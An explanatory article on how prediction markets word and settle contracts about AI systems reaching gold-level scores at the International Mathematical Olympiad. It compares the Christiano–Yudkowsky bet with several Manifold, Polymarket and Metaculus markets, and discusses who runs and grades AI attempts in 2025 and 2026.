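# Resolution criteria for prediction markets on AI competition results

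## How a market turns a competition result into yes or no

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Most of the trade is in sport, politics and cryptocurrency prices. In the year to February 2026, traders exchanged $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on Polymarket, the two dominant platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026).

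A small share of prediction markets concern how AI systems perform on hard problems. Since 2022, forecasters have put odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly mathematics contest for school students. "An AI wins gold" leaves open, among other things, which AI counts, what rules it must follow and who marks its answers. Each market therefore has resolution criteria, the written rules that fix which facts settle it as yes or no. A resolver, which can be a person, company or voting system, applies those rules. Most criteria also name a resolution source, the website, organisation or publication that the resolver will treat as evidence.

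### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and a trader thinks the event has a 55% chance. She would gain 60 cents if it happens and lose 40 cents if it doesn't, so she expects to make 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.15, or 15 cents. In general, a trader who puts the chance at q and pays p expects to make q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p. Traders have a reason to buy when their q is above the price and to sell when it is below, and their orders move the price until the two sides balance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, interpret the resulting price as the market's probability for the event, assuming that traders are indifferent to risk. They consider this assumption reasonable because the sums at stake are usually small.

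The price isn't necessarily the traders' average opinion, though, as the economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum and the price is 80 cents. A yes contract then costs four times as much as a no contract, so each no-bettor gets four times as many contracts as each yes-bettor. Every yes contract must be matched by a no contract, so there must be four yes-bettors for each no-bettor. This means four traders in five think the chance is above 80%, but the price doesn't show how far above.

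If a market is well calibrated, contracts that trade at 62 cents should pay out about 62% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this on 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts from Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied by subject. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before a contract closed. Political prices were too close to 50 cents. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the close corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%. Le gives no separate estimate for technology questions, so treating a price as a probability is a working assumption for AI contests.

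All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether the event happened. A contract pays when the resolver declares an outcome, so traders are pricing the chance of that declaration. Wolfers and Zitzewitz ask for contracts that are clear and "easily adjudicated", and they give examples of carefully worded contracts that unexpected events made unclear. In 1994 the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, sold contracts on how many US Senate seats each party would win. The day after the election, with some votes still uncounted, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama left the Democrats for the Republicans. In another market, Siemens employees traded on whether a software project would reach the client on schedule, and the client moved the deadline. Traders could have forecast the vote or the project perfectly and still not known what their contracts were worth.

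### The parts of a criterion

Here is a short invented contract of the kind that appears on these platforms:

> *Will an AI reach gold at the 2027 IMO?* This market resolves yes if a single AI system, publicly released before the contest, attempts the six problems of the 2027 IMO within the contestants' time limits and without human help, and the IMO's own markers give it a total at or above the gold cut-off. The IMO must confirm the score on its website by August 31, 2027. Otherwise, the market resolves no. The market's creator decides how it resolves.

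It has seven working parts, and a change to any of them can flip the outcome.

| Part | In this contract | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The six problems of the 2027 IMO | "Olympiad-level problems" would let in older or easier papers |
| Qualifying system | One system, already on public release | Without this, an unreleased research model counts |
| Conditions | Contestants' hours, no human help | Without a time limit, an attempt that takes a week counts |
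| Pass mark | The gold cut-off for that year | "At least 35 points" would fix the bar in advance |
| Deadline | Confirmation by August 31, 2027 | A score that the IMO confirms on September 1 counts only under a later date |
| Resolution source | The IMO's website | "Credible media reports" would accept a company's announcement |
| Resolver | The market's creator | Another resolver might take a different view of "human help" |

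Suppose a company announces in late July 2027 that its newest unreleased model scored a perfect 42 on the IMO, with former medallists as the markers. The contract would resolve to no, because the public cannot use the model, the IMO's markers never saw the proofs, and the IMO's website lists no score to confirm the claim. Most readers of the headline would assume the answer was yes. A trader who bought yes at 70 cents because of the headline would lose the 70 cents, even though she was right about the mathematics.

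The platforms divide their rules in much the same way. In its regulatory filings, Kalshi separates the payout criterion, the source agency, the expiration date and the settlement value of $1. Polymarket gives every market a resolution source, an end date and instructions for edge cases, and warns traders that these rules, not the title, define how the market resolves. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question checklist for its moderators. One item that matters a great deal for AI contests is that the headline should make neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. The invented contract fails this test because its title refers to "an AI" but its criteria cover only a publicly released one.

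The other item is whether the author wants to forecast what the named source reports or the true answer. Suppose the IMO marks an AI's proofs, tells the developer the score and posts nothing. A market about what the IMO's website reports would resolve to no, but a market about the true answer might accept a letter from the IMO's president. Metaculus assumes that the author means the true answer unless the text stresses otherwise, and it advises authors to list fallback sources. The invented contract lists no fallback, and under its terms the IMO "must confirm the score on its website", so a strict resolver would probably choose no.

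Four platforms host most of the relevant questions, and each settles them differently. On Manifold, people bet mana, a play currency they cannot cash out. The user who wrote the question normally resolves it. Under Manifold's guide for moderators, moderators may overturn a blatantly wrong ruling but should leave a defensible one alone. Metaculus users submit probabilities and trade nothing, so the site does not regard itself as strictly a prediction market. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they may also declare it ambiguous or annul it, in which case nobody receives a score. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. Repeated disputes go to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA. Kalshi, which US derivatives regulators oversee, resolves its own markets. According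 to its *Market Outcomes*, the company applies the contract's terms to information from the source named in the contract.

### What the Olympiad measures

The IMO suits such contracts because it happens on fixed dates, uses new problems and produces a numerical score. Each country sends up to six students; in 2026, 666 contestants from 117 teams took part in Shanghai, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. They work alone, with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring in books, calculators or computers. They write full solutions, so a correct final answer without a proof earns little.

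Each of the six solutions receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42. The IMO sets the marks through a negotiation it calls coordination. Host-appointed coordinators and the leaders of the contestant's team read each script separately, then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the case goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury, the body of all team leaders.

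Both sides work from a marking scheme that the Jury approves before the contest. The coordinator Evan Chen, who writes as vEnhance, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). He believes the schemes are technically internal documents and is deliberately vague about them, but his examples give a sense of how fine the distinctions are. The scheme for problem 5 in 2024 had about a dozen items, but only two mattered for almost all scripts, and each gave one point for a particular idea. The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that he several times had to call the head of the problem team over to assure a leader that it was that strict. Without the scheme, someone outside the IMO who marks an AI's proof can usually tell a complete solution from a worthless one, but partial credit is harder to reproduce.

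A single point of partial credit can decide a medal. In 2026 one member of the British team solved four problems completely, scored nothing on another and got one point on problem 6. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists a total of 29, exactly the gold boundary, and a gold medal.

### Why gold has no fixed score

The boundary was set at 29 only after the marking was over. Under the IMO's regulations, the Jury may give medals to no more than half of the contestants unless two thirds of its members approve a larger number, and gold, silver and bronze must be approximately in the ratio 1:2:3. If half of the contestants receive medals, about one sixth of those medals are gold, or one for every twelve contestants. With 666 contestants, the ideal was 333 medals: 55.5 gold, 111 silver and 166.5 bronze.

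Real scores never divide so neatly, because everyone on the same total gets the same medal. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reconstructs the options open to the Jury in each year since 1986. In 2026 the Jury could give either 313 or 349 medals, with no option in between. It chose 349, which was 16 more than half the number of contestants: 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze. It also gave medals to more than half the contestants in 2024 and 2025.

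| Year | Contestants | Gold cut-off | Silver cut-off | Bronze cut-off | Gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55 |

The gold cutoff jumped to 35 in 2025 because five of the six problems were accessible and the last was extremely hard. Many strong students solved exactly five, and vEnhance counts 45 contestants tied on 35 points. A cutoff of 35 gave 72 golds, while 36 would have given 27. The ideal number was about 53, so 35 was the closer option.

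The medal boundaries depend on the Jury's judgement as well as on the marks. Since 2015 the Jury has voted on them using charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the underlying scores, to make it harder for leaders to favour their own students. Myers tested several fixed formulas against past decisions to see whether one could replace the vote. The rule "never exceed half" fails to predict the total number of medals in 17 of the 41 years from 1986 to 2026, and "get as close to half as possible" fails in nine. In 2024, three of the formulas would have set the gold cut-off above 29 and given 46 golds, where the Jury gave 58.

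The gold cut-off since 1984 has ranged from 24 points in 2021 to a perfect 42 in 1987, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. An AI that solves four problems completely and gets nothing on the other two scores 28 points. That would have earned gold in 2021, but it falls one point short in 2024 and 2026 and seven short in 2025. A market that asks for "gold" is therefore partly a bet on how hard the problems are for several hundred teenage contestants. Manifold had a separate market on the cut-off, *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*, with the official IMO website as its resolution source. A criterion of "at least 35 points" removes this uncertainty, but it also removes the comparison with human medallists that made the question interesting to most people.

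Read literally, no AI can win one of these medals at all. The regulations reserve them for contestants, who must be school students, and they keep computers out of the examination room. "Gold" for an AI can only mean that somebody gave its solutions a total at or above the students' cut-off, and the attempt behind that total may take any of three forms:

- In an official attempt, the competition's organisers receive the AI's solutions and grade them under their own rules. Google DeepMind's 35 points in 2025 are an example; Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried the confirmation that Google quoted from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar.
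- In a developer-run attempt, the AI's maker runs the system and arranges the grading itself.
- In a third-party attempt, people outside both the developer and the organisers run the system, as the evaluation project MathArena did when it tried publicly available models on the 2025 problems.

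## Six contracts on AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same for a version of its Gemini model. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. OpenAI arranged its own marking, while the IMO's coordinators marked Google's proofs. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

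Since 2021, people had been forecasting whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Six of the contracts they used did not all settle the same way, though they sound so alike that most readers would expect them to.

| Contract | What it required besides a gold-level score | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet (2022) | An AI built before that year's IMO, working within the contestants' hours | The two men's agreement | Christiano confirmed that an AI had succeeded |
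| Manifold's market on the bet | The same | A statement from either man | Yes |
| Manifold's "IMO 2025" market | The 2025 problems, contestants' hours, no internet, a report by August 20, 2025 | Reliable publications, as its creator reads them | OpenAI's and Google's reports met the written terms |
| Manifold's market on accessible models | A model that some outsiders could use before the exam | Its creator's judgement | No, on July 29, 2025 |
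| Polymarket's 2025 contract | A win under the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | The websites of those two projects | Last trades put yes at 0.1 cents |
| Metaculus' date question | An open-source AI | Metaculus' administrators | Still open after the 2025 results |

### The Grand Challenge and its open-source rule

Much of the disagreement in the last column comes from one rule in the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by researchers in automated theorem proving for how an AI should attempt gold. The challenge gives the AI each problem as a formal statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and requires a formal proof in return. The AI has four and a half hours for each paper, as the contestants do, with unlimited computing power but no internet, and it gets no partial credit. Its developers must release it as open-source software before the first day of the IMO.

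The release rule requires the system to be public before the exam so that anyone can rerun it afterwards and check that its developers did not adjust it after seeing the problems. Without such a rule, as one trader on Manifold complained, outsiders have to take the developer's word. But the rule also excludes every company that keeps its best model private, as both OpenAI and Google did in July 2025.

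The six contracts differ in how they handle the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement. Christiano and Yudkowsky dropped it, as did the creator of Manifold's "IMO 2025" market. The creator of the market on accessible models kept a weaker version. Metaculus includes the requirement in its question's title. Polymarket's contract doesn't mention open-source software, but it names the Grand Challenge as a resolution source, so the requirement applies indirectly.

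### The bet of 2022

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, had been arguing about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive, and wanted a near-term event on which their views differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their choice of whether an AI made before the IMO could get gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put his own probability at under 8% and Yudkowsky's at over 16%.

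The winner would get "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits, rather than money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1, whose base-2 logarithm is about 0.13. Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much as Christiano because he was backing the less likely outcome.

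Christiano also committed in advance to how he would change his forecasts if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze would not change either probability, because he thought those results much more likely than gold.

His 8% was well above his first instinct, which was that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He changed his mind the same week, after looking up old problems and medal cut-offs. Some kinds of problem suit machines, such as geometry, three-variable inequalities and certain equations. He later estimated that a program good at these and at the easiest problems could reach gold in 10–20% of years. The bet covered four IMOs, and if each has a 15% chance of a paper on which such a program could win gold, the chance of at least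 one in four is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. So the bet depended a fair amount on whether the problem selectors happened to set a machine-friendly paper, and whether anybody had a program ready for it.

Christiano cared more about his prediction that machines would fail on the hardest problem, which he gave them a 4% chance of solving. He used a fixed rule to define the hardest problem. It would usually be problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which was algebra, but failed on problem 3, which was combinatorics, so the substitution changed the outcome. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's system solved it. Christiano lost on gold that year but would have won on the hardest problem.

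In 2024, the systems scored 28 points, one below the gold cut-off. One more point would not have settled the bet, because they took up to three days on some problems and the bet allowed four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

### A market on what two people would say

A Manifold user named Austin turned the bet into a market within days. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces the two men's statements and adds a single rule, that the market resolves yes if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded.

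Traders were far more optimistic than either bettor. Early in 2022 one of them reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. By early 2025 it was above 80%, after OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had done well on other mathematics tests. The price then fell, and was at 45% shortly before the exam. Traders pointed to the models' weakness in combinatorics and to a test that spring in which leading language models scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that gold had been unlikely that year according to prediction markets, which is only barely correct at a price of 45%.

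OpenAI's announcement sent the price to 93%. At that point, a commenter on Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards. According to a later comment, the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Manifold cancelled a twin of this market, apparently a sweepstakes version with cash prizes, by marking it N/A on December 9, 2024, seven months before the exam that decided the main market.

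### "Built before the IMO" or "by the end of 2025"

For three years nobody was sure what Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to. Yudkowsky called the Grand Challenge's release rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a true proposition true, so he restated his forecast as over 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's summary of the bet refers to an AI *made before the IMO*. The market's description contains both phrases, and its title used the later date, the end of 2025.

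These come apart for any system that somebody finishes after the exam it is tested on.

| Attempt | "An AI built before the IMO gets gold" | "The capability exists by the end of 2025" |
|---|---|---|
| A model finished in June 2025 solves the 2025 paper in July | Yes | Yes |
| A model finished in October 2025 solves the 2025 paper in November | No | Arguably yes, if it never saw the solutions |
| A model finished in January 2025 solves the 2024 paper in February | No | Arguably yes, on the same condition |

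Traders on Manifold began disputing the third row early in 2025, when OpenAI released o3-mini and they wondered who would try it on the 2024 problems. A trader called AdamK argued that a gold on that exam should count. The bet named the 2024 IMO among its years and allowed time until the end of 2025, so he thought a new model could take an old exam as long as it had never seen the questions. EricNeyman replied with a hypothetical case in which a new model gets gold on the 2024 exam, but no model built before the 2025 IMO gets gold on the 2025 exam. In both years, the systems that existed before the exam would have failed to get gold on it, and he could see no reading of the description under which the bet should resolve yes.

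Other traders were worried about contamination, since solutions to IMO problems appear on several websites within a day or so. A model trained after that may reproduce a proof it could never have found itself, and it is hard to check a developer's assurance that the problems were filtered out of the training data.

Christiano settled the point in the comments. He said he would judge only on the 2025 IMO, because his criterion had required an AI built before the exam, as in the Grand Challenge. He expected Yudkowsky to agree. Someone then asked why the market ran until December if only a July exam counted. One trader suggested that a lab might build its system before the exam, have it take the exam on time and keep the result secret for months.

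Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the IMO. He thinks he would have said 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 paper at any time until the end of that year. He would have given a much higher figure for any old paper at any time, but he considered that reading obviously not what either man had in mind. For him, the two serious readings were only two percentage points apart in 2022. They were probably further apart by 2025, since an AI that could do the paper by December looked much more plausible by then.

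Even after this, Yudkowsky's reading could have decided the market, because it needed only one of the two men to say yes. One trader on Manifold described it as biased towards yes for that reason. Suppose a company had announced a doubtful gold in December 2025, and each man had an independent 30% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one would accept it would have been 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Christiano acknowledged the problem. He said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, but that it would not be crazy and the market would probably resolve yes. Yudkowsky had told traders only that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up.

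### Christiano's clarification

In July 2025 Christiano posted a long comment on how he would judge the bet. He would look for a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems to get gold. Most of the comment covers cases he doubted would arise. Its rules are the most detailed for any of the six contracts.

**Grading.** As in the Grand Challenge, the AI gets no partial credit. Each complete solution earns seven points, so the AI's total is always a multiple of seven, and any cut-off from 29 to 35 requires five complete solutions. The 2024 and 2025 cut-offs for students were six points apart, but under this rule an AI would have needed the same number of complete solutions in both years.

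If a company attempted the IMO, Christiano expected it to grade itself, and he would accept its conclusion as long as that looked defensible. He did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. If there was serious doubt about how contest markers would treat the proofs, and no defensible claim to gold, he would resolve to his own probability that they deserved full credit on enough problems, assuming the AI had an effective team leader to argue its case. He would lean towards no if a proof was so strange that no human could have submitted it, for instance because of its length.

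The AI could write either a prose proof to the contestants' standard or a formal proof in any system. For prose, it could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one per problem for marking. For a formal proof, someone has to translate the problem first, and the translation can give away part of the solution. Christiano's test was whether the formal version would meaningfully help a human contestant who already had the original. For example, if contestants had to find all numbers with some property and prove their answer, the translators were not allowed to supply the numbers.

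**Run times.** The system had to finish within 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. A lab may report times only for the problems its system solved. Christiano would then assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly and failed on one of the other two, it would have had about 4.5 hours for those two, or 2.25 hours each. If the lab reported two hours for the one it solved, he would give full credit. If the lab reported three hours, he would give no credit for that problem unless the system included an explicit algorithm for allocating time.

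If the lab published no run times, he would ask for them. If it didn't answer and the design seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, he would assume that the lab had gone over the limit and was withholding details for that reason. He noted that this case might come up.

The software, the computer cluster, and the choice of version and settings for the attempt must all be in place before the IMO. Nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems, and he ruled out making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. He would give the developers the benefit of the doubt for an attempt within a week of the IMO, but would become more suspicious with a longer delay, because a lab that had its system ready would have no real reason to wait.

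In the end, he needed very little of this. The announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) describes two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language from the official problem statements. The announcement came within days of the exam. Google also reported that its model worked in ordinary language and within the time limit.

Christiano's refusal to quibble over a point was the only rule that could have made a difference. Both systems scored 35, exactly the gold cut-off, so a single deduction from OpenAI's five proofs would have left it on 34, a silver for a student. One commenter on the announcement suspected that fairer judges might have docked it just below gold. That would probably not have mattered under Christiano's rules, because he would have accepted a defensible claim that all five solutions were complete. Google's 35 came from the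 IMO's own markers, so the bet would have resolved yes two days later anyway.

### The stricter market for 2025

The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* wanted clearer criteria and an earlier deadline than the market on the bet had. Only the 2025 problem set counted. The AI had the same time limit as the contestants and could not use the internet or see the problems beforehand, but it could use any amount of computing power. It could read and write either formal or ordinary mathematics. Reliable publications had to report the result by August 20, 2025, a month after the IMO's closing date.

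The one-month limit was a compromise. It gave a lab enough time to check and publish its results, but was short enough that the solutions were unlikely to enter a model's training data. One trader asked which time zone applied and pointed out that the problems would be public for more than a month, because the IMO lasts about ten days and the exam falls in the middle. The creator chose local time at the contest site and kept the official closing date, since a few extra days made no real difference.

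A more serious objection on Manifold was that the rules did not require labs to finish their AI before the exam. A lab could read the problems, adjust its program to suit them, and keep trying. The market's creator agreed that this was possible and thought it would be hard to prevent. Most top models are private, so a rule about when a system was finished could be enforced only by requiring it to be open source, which would exclude the labs most likely to succeed. He wanted a result like DeepMind's 2024 attempt to count if it reached gold within the time limit, but he could not find a verification rule that would allow it and still prevent cheating. His market was looser than the bet on this point, since Christiano insisted that nobody touch the system after seeing the problems.

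The price moved much like that of the market on the bet. It fell from 77% in the spring to 38% shortly before the exam, when the market on the bet was at about 45%. The gap may partly reflect the extra ways the market on the bet could resolve yes, such as an announcement in the autumn or a generous ruling from Yudkowsky. OpenAI and Google then reported results that met every written term a month before the deadline, so the creator had little room to resolve the market any way but yes.

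### The market on models that outsiders could use

Neither model was available to the public when the exam took place. OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and Google planned to give trusted testers access first. The lack of public access was decisive for Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025).

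Its creator interpreted "publicly accessible" leniently. The public had to know about the model, and there had to be credible evidence that some people outside the lab had been able to run it and produce the solutions. A model in external safety testing would qualify, but AlphaProof, which only Google staff could use, would not. A similar Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, stood at 12% in July.

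The creator had hoped to avoid making his own ruling by following the market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet. His market would resolve yes if that one resolved yes because of an accessible AI, and no if it resolved no. But the other market resolved yes because of two private models, a case he had not planned for, so he had to decide for himself. On July 29 he called it a clear no, relying on MathArena, whose third-party attempts with publicly available models had fallen far short of gold.

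A trader objected that researchers had just published a paper in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a publicly available model, solved five of the six problems. The trader suggested that the market should wait in case others found clever ways to prompt older models. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled a solution 20 times. He added that any model could solve all six problems if the prompt included the solutions and asked the model to repeat them. Once solutions are public, people who write prompts can unintentionally steer a model towards them. He promised that if anyone found a prompt that got gold on the 2025 exam, and the same prompt then got gold or nearly so on the 2026 exam with the same models, he would admit his error and pay every yes-bettor twice what they would have won.

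His ruling fits the purpose he had stated months earlier, to keep information about the IMO from reaching the model, but the contract's wording was looser. The question was whether members of the public would be able to get gold-level solutions out of a model "once the problems are posted online", and it set no deadline and no limit on prompting. He had recognized this himself, reflecting that it might have been better to ask whether an AI would produce its solutions on the days of the exam.

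### Polymarket's contract and its two sources

Polymarket's contract was much shorter. It would pay out if any AI "gets a gold medal" at the IMO before the end of 2025. Its two resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a fund that rewards publicly shared AI models for Olympiad mathematics. The contract would resolve to yes if either source demonstrated before the deadline that an AI had won "the challenge/prize".

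According to Struct, a site that records trades on Polymarket, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on this contract. The last trades were at 0.1 cents for yes and 99.9 cents for no, even though two AI systems had reached gold level months earlier.

The text allows at least three readings. On the most literal one, an AI has to receive a medal, which the IMO's regulations make impossible. On a looser reading, "gold medal" means a gold-level score, which Google had achieved, as the IMO president confirmed. The third reading relies on the contract's named sources and requires an AI to win the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. OpenAI and Google could not win either with private models, and their proofs were in ordinary language, while the Grand Challenge required Lean. The IMO is not among the named sources, so its president's statement was not the evidence the contract called for. The contract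 resolved no, which was consistent with both the first and third readings.

A small Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, shows how much the named sources mattered. It covered several school Olympiads, and its criterion was that the AI "must win Gold" in the competition before the end of 2025. The wording is almost the same as Polymarket's first sentence, but without a named source. The market's creator resolved the mathematics question to yes.

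Before the exam, a trader on Manifold noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at about 70%. Another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If both markets had used dollars and described the same event, a trader could have bought yes for 30 cents on a real-money market and no for 30 cents on Manifold, then collected $1 whatever happened. But the contracts described different events. In July 2025 the real-money yes was heading for zero and Manifold's no was worthless, so a trader who bought both would have lost the full 60 cents.

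### A question with a date for an answer

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asks for a date rather than a yes or no answer, so forecasters assign probabilities to a range of dates. The question opened in March 2021 and can stay open until 2100. The criteria require a score equivalent to gold on the most recent IMO at the time, so older exams do not count. They do not specify how soon after the exam the attempt must come, so a system could in principle take the July exam the following spring.

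In March 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 2025 to 2028. The question stayed open after the July results because neither system was open-source. That autumn the estimate was August 15, 2026, shortly after the next IMO, so the forecast had barely moved on news that decided the Manifold markets. Forecasters may have been considering the gap between private and open models all along, which would explain the small change. Unlike the other questions, this one provides information about that gap.

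### Polymarket tries again

On November 12, 2025, Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025). It repeats the earlier contract's first sentence with new dates, its two sources and its clause about the challenge or prize. The earlier contract was still trading then, so anyone could see what had happened to a gold-level score under this wording.

Even so, the price was high for most of the spring. Yes shares traded at 57 to 82 cents in April and May, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, and Orrery's *The market moved*, an automatic price alert, reported a price of 73 cents. In May Polymarket displayed 61% at the top of its page, 71% further down and 75% in a written summary, presumably because it updated them at different times. The summary attributed the high price to the leading labs' rapid progress and mentioned the rules on official participation only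 as an uncertainty. It did not discuss whether the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize was likely to recognise a winner.

It took little money to set these prices. By mid-June, 99 traders had exchanged about $6,000 in total. In the trades that Struct lists, yes rose from 70 cents to 82 cents over nine days, while purchases of yes totaled about $84. One account was on the other side of most of those purchases, buying no at 18 cents.

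At the July 2026 IMO, this time several AI systems solved every problem. According to Polymarket's summary, official IMO graders verified perfect scores of 42 for Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. In August the price of yes was 15%, though an older part of the same page gave 22%. Somebody who bought 100 yes contracts at 82 cents in June would have paid $82 for contracts now worth $15, even though AI had since done better at the IMO than the contract's title seemed to require.

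According to the August summary, the price fell because a score on the problems is different from official entry as a contestant. On that literal reading of "gold medal", the contract could never have paid. But it runs until December 31, 2026, and would still pay if the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize declared a winner by then, or if Polymarket clarified that a gold-level score is enough. A price of 15% is roughly what traders would pay for the chance of either, though with only $10,014 traded in nine months, it may also be left over from before most traders stopped following the contract.

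## Who runs the attempt and who grades it

At the IMO, invigilators watch students work and coordinators mark what they hand in. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the Jury approves both the scores and the Chief Invigilator's report on the conduct of the exams. An AI's score also depends on supervision and marking, but often the company runs the system on its own computers and, at most, sends the proofs to outsiders for marking. The marks can therefore be official even when the only evidence of how the system was run is the company's own account.

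| Route | Who runs the system | Who grades | What outsiders take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official attempt, on the developer's machines | The developer | The competition's markers | Time, computing power, human help |
| Official attempt, on the organisers' machines | The organisers | The competition's markers | Little about the run |
| Developer-run attempt | The developer | Graders the developer arranges | The run and the marks |
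| Third-party attempt | Outsiders | Graders the outsiders arrange | The marks, and that the outsiders used the model well |
| Computer-checked proof | Anyone | A proof-checking program | How the proof came about, and that it proves the right statement |

### The two scores of 35 in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published the five proofs behind their scores. The IMO's coordinators had marked Google's proofs, and three former IMO medallists had marked OpenAI's. According to Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, the medallists worked independently and finalized a score only when all three agreed.

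The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow. He also said the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

His two statements are compatible. Coordinators can mark a proof without knowing who wrote it, because its correctness does not depend on its author. But they cannot tell from the text how long the system took, or whether somebody at the company pointed it towards the right idea. Zira Daily (2025) quoted the IMO as saying that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems, which suggests that the IMO regarded the runs as the companies' own affair. For both Google and OpenAI, the only evidence that the system kept to the time limit and had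 no human help is the company's own word. By taking the official route, Google had its proofs marked by people who had the marking scheme and did not work for Google.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI had not taken that route. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the IMO had emailed about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. A person involved in the IMO's arrangements replied that OpenAI could probably have joined if it had asked.

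They also disagreed about timing. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, said the companies working with the IMO had met its representatives on July 16 and agreed to announce nothing before July 28. OpenAI announced its results on July 19, soon after the closing ceremony. Brown said an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited at the board's request and then received permission to publish. It did so on July 21.

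An embargo like this can determine how a market resolves. A contract requiring the IMO's confirmation within a week of the closing ceremony would have resolved yes, because the IMO let Google publish early. If the IMO had insisted on July 28, the contract would have resolved no on the same proofs and score. Developer-run attempts have no such delay, so a short deadline favours them unless the contract excludes them.

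### What "officially graded" can mean

Google DeepMind (2025) described itself as part of an "inaugural cohort" whose results had been "officially graded and certified". Some of the people who marked the students' scripts disliked such language. A volunteer who helped set and grade that year's problems calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" in the essay *IMO 2025* (2025). The volunteer argues that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from sending solutions through channels that the people in charge of the problems and the coordination have endorsed.

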